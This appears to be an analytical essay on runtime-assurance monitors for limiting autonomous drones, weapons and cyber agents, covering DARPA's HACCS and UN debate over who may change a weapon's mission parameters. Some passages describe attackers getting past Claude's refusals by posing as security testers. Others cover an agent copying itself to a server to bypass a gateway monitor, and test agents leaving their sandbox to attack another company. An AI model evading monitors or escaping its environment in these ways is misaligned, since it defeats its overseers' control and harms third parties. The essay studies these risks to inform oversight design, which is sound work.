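Suppose a drone flies at 50 m/s straight towards its boundary and needs 255 m to turn. Once a second, its monitor decides whether to leave the planner in control. At 350 m from the boundary, another second under the planner would leave 300 m, so the monitor allows it. At 300 m, another second would leave only 250 m, which is too little, so the recovery function takes over immediately. With no wind, delays or navigation error, the drone turns about 45 m short of the boundary.

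The monitor does not need to predict what the planner will do or determine why. It responds the same way whether the planner heads for the boundary because of a programming error or because it has found a better target on the other side.

In the original Simplex design, engineers prove in advance that the backup controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. Before carrying out an action, the system checks whether a safe manoeuvre would still be available afterwards. If not, it rejects the action and follows the last manoeuvre that passed the check. The paper proves that this prevents collisions in groups of simulated F-16s flown by neural networks, even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. The proof depends on an accurate model of how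 the aircraft moves, so it would not cover a drone whose wing had been damaged in a way the model left out.

Nagarajan and colleagues write that under F3269, the monitor, switch and backup must meet the level of assurance that the planner's job would otherwise require. Every situation in which the planner operates needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer must add it or keep the planner out of that situation.

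One example in the standard is a German cargo drone project that uses runtime assurance to end the flight if the aircraft crosses its geofence. Another is a learning autopilot in a crewed aircraft, with the pilot as a second backup. A fielded weapon has no pilot to take over if the first backup fails.

The standard also aims to let engineers upgrade the planner without repeating the whole approval. This would suit weapons whose software changes every few weeks, but the approval would cover only the limits that the monitor enforces. A new planner might stay inside the geofence but choose worse targets.

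### Why "attack only this network" is harder

Nagarajan and colleagues list duration, altitude, speed and area among the limits that runtime assurance can enforce. A monitor can express each of these as a number and calculate how close the aircraft is to the limit. A rule about a network largely lacks the numerical values and measurable distances that this calculation requires.

| What the monitor needs | "Stay inside this square" | "Attack only this network" |
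|---|---|---|
| A measurement | Position, with an estimated error | Who owns each machine, which its address only suggests |
| Time to react | The distance to the boundary shrinks gradually | A single message can reach a machine outside |
| A safe fallback | Turn back or land | Stop, which may leave a system half-altered |
| A protected place to run | A separate unit on the aircraft | Often a computer that the agent has broken into |

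The network rule is easiest to enforce while the agent runs on its operator's own computer. If all its traffic passes through a gateway with a list of 256 permitted addresses, the gateway can block every other destination. The list may still be wrong, for example if the target has moved to a new provider and another customer now uses its old address.

The gateway also can't check what happens beyond a permitted machine. An agent might tell a permitted server to delete the server's backups, which could be on another company's computers. If the agent copies itself to that server, it can use the server's connections to bypass the gateway. The designer could send a monitor with each copy, but that monitor would run on a machine that the agent may control.

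A rule about physical targets raises the same recognition problem. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asks states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. A monitor might learn to recognise a tank, but the bus looks the same in military and civilian use.

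*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) moves runtime assurance closer to this problem by applying it to perception, the software that interprets sensor data. It warns that copies of a learned component can share the same faults, and favours different methods or sensors that are less likely to fail together. This approach works well for avoiding collisions, because a simple program can detect a solid object ahead without knowing what it is. Choosing a lawful target, however, requires knowing what the object is and often who is using it.

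A designer could use a second learned model as the monitor. It might recognise a hospital's server that a simple filter would miss, but engineers could not verify it the way they verify a geofence, and text that misled the first model might also mislead the second. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers must design the switching rule for each use. Writing that rule is most of the difficulty for a network attack.

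### HACCS, an attempt to build limited cyber agents

In August 2017 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invited proposals for autonomous software agents that would use known software flaws to enter networks infected by a botnet, a large group of hijacked devices, and disable the malware there. *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyber-adversary Systems (HACCS)* (2017) says this had to work even if the networks' owners did not know about the infection and were not taking part. Any mistake would therefore harm those owners, who were mostly neutral third parties.

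Welchia, the 2003 worm that tried to remove another worm, had little more than an expiry date to restrain it. DARPA wanted an agent with many more limits. The agent could be barred from some types of network or device, and rules would confine its movement between machines. It would shut down cleanly when it finished or found no botnet on the network. Stealth was not a priority, which removed one common reason for making such software hard to inspect.

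The programme had three phases of 16 months, with rising targets:

| Target | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in detecting botnets and identifying devices | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Share of the agent's code verified | 30% | 75% | 95% |
| Simulated network layouts for the agent to work in | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Rules of operation | No target | Stated formally | Verified formally |

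Even 95% accuracy could send agents into many clean networks. Suppose a scan of a million networks, 10,000 of them infected, misclassifies 5% of the infected networks and 5% of the clean ones. It would flag 9,500 infected networks and 49,500 clean ones. The rule that an agent must leave a clean network would limit the harm, but only after the agent had broken in.

Formal verification would not guarantee that a built-in limit holds. A proof can establish that an agent never touches a device it has classified as medical equipment, but not that the agent classifies every device correctly.

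HACCS was still running in the summer of 2020, when a DARPA official told reporters it was "making strides", according to Janes (2020). DARPA had warned in its call for proposals that some researchers would need permission to publish, and the agency does not appear to have released results comparing the agents with the targets in the table. HACCS is therefore good evidence of which limits its planners thought necessary, but it provides almost no evidence that anyone can build them.

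Its plan to verify nearly all of the agent's code also suits a conventional program much better than a large learned model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says complete verification of realistic systems with learned components is still infeasible, and recommends enforcement during operation as a practical complement to testing. A modern version of HACCS would probably have to verify the monitor and leave the planner unverified, and it would still face the problem of recognising a network.

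### Cyber operations run largely by AI

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described two such operations in 2025. In August it reported that a criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and extort money from them. In November it described a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as whether to move from reconnaissance to breaking in.

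Neither account describes a scope limit that the attackers built in, such as an expiry date or a separate check on the target. In the spying campaign, people chose the targets and approved the main steps, so the visible restraint was human supervision. The lack of any description of built-in limits is only weak evidence that there were none. The attackers may have told the agent to stay within certain networks, and Anthropic may have had no reason to publish that because it was explaining what the agent could do.

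Anthropic had built a limit into Claude by training it to refuse harmful requests. The spies got past it by presenting their work as legitimate security testing, so the model applied its training to a false description of the situation. Claude also made mistakes during the campaign, such as reporting login details that did not work. An agent that makes such mistakes could misidentify whose network it is on.

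Anthropic responded by closing the attackers' accounts. It could do this because the agent depended on a model running on the company's servers, much as a Starlink terminal depends on SpaceX's network. This would not work against attackers who run a downloaded model on their own machines.

In the main case from 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their assigned test environment in July and attacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days, according to METR (2026), which sent staff to OpenAI to investigate. The boundary of a test environment is an enforced limit, so the incident is evidence that capable agents can get past enforced limits as well as instructions.

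### Who may change the mission?

The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS said states should ensure that a weapon can't "significantly" change its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". These parameters would include the search area, the duration and the types of target.

Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, reports that some participants in a January 2026 discussion objected to the word "significantly". The objection is sound, because if a weapon may enlarge its search area by 5% whenever it likes on the grounds that the change is insignificant, 15 such changes will double the area. The draft was stricter by the final session, and Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the draft's assurance that only a human can change the target and mission parameters.

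An engineer could satisfy most of the clause with existing methods:

- **Protected storage.** The planner can read the parameters but can't write to the memory that holds them. A separate monitor enforces them.
- **Signed changes.** The monitor accepts a new parameter only with an authorised person's digital signature. The weapon carries the key that checks signatures but not the one that creates them, so the planner can't approve its own request. If an enemy jams the link, the old parameters stay in force.
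- **Frozen recognition.** The software that identifies targets does not learn during the mission. Otherwise the stored target type could remain "tank" while the weapon gradually came to classify tractors as tanks.

Freezing a weapon's learning during a mission also prevents it from adapting to a new decoy or camouflage. A designer could let the navigation software keep learning, provided that the monitor has its own way of determining position.

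These measures do not stop a planner from interpreting a fixed parameter broadly. If the permitted target is "the air-defence network", a planner may conclude that the network includes the power station that supplies it. The weapon would then attack something its commander may never have considered, even though no stored value has changed. A list of specific objects or coordinates would prevent this, but it would also make the weapon useless against a launcher that moves.

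Turkey's position leaves another gap. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said shortly before the group adopted its report that it understood the text to allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters a person had authorised earlier. Choosing a new route inside a fixed boundary is fairly harmless, but if self-protection lets a weapon attack whatever threatens it, the enemy's behaviour determines its targets.

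It also matters which part of a system holds the limits. CSIS argues that software that selects targets and directs drones should itself count as an autonomous weapon. Limits on each drone would not be enough to restrain such software, because a program that commands 500 single-strike drones can still order 500 attacks. EJIL: Talk! points out that the parts of a network that find, check and attack a target may change with circumstances, so a monitor attached to one part could miss a decision made in another. The commanding software would need its own cap on attacks, enforced at a point that every order must pass through.

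The adopted report left the clause out. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news weekly, compared the report with the June draft and found that it also dropped the ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. Israel had argued that the law requires a reasonable assessment of expected harm before an attack, not a forecast of the weapon's own effects. The United States had called the ban redundant because another clause already required lawful use.

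The group also dropped a requirement that states be able to predict, trace and explain how these weapons work. Turkey said that absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan replied that it wanted predictable systems, not absolute predictability. Runtime assurance partly answers both, because a monitor can predictably keep a weapon inside its search area even if nobody can predict its path there. The monitor can't limit the weapon's choice of target as predictably unless it can recognise what the weapon must not attack.
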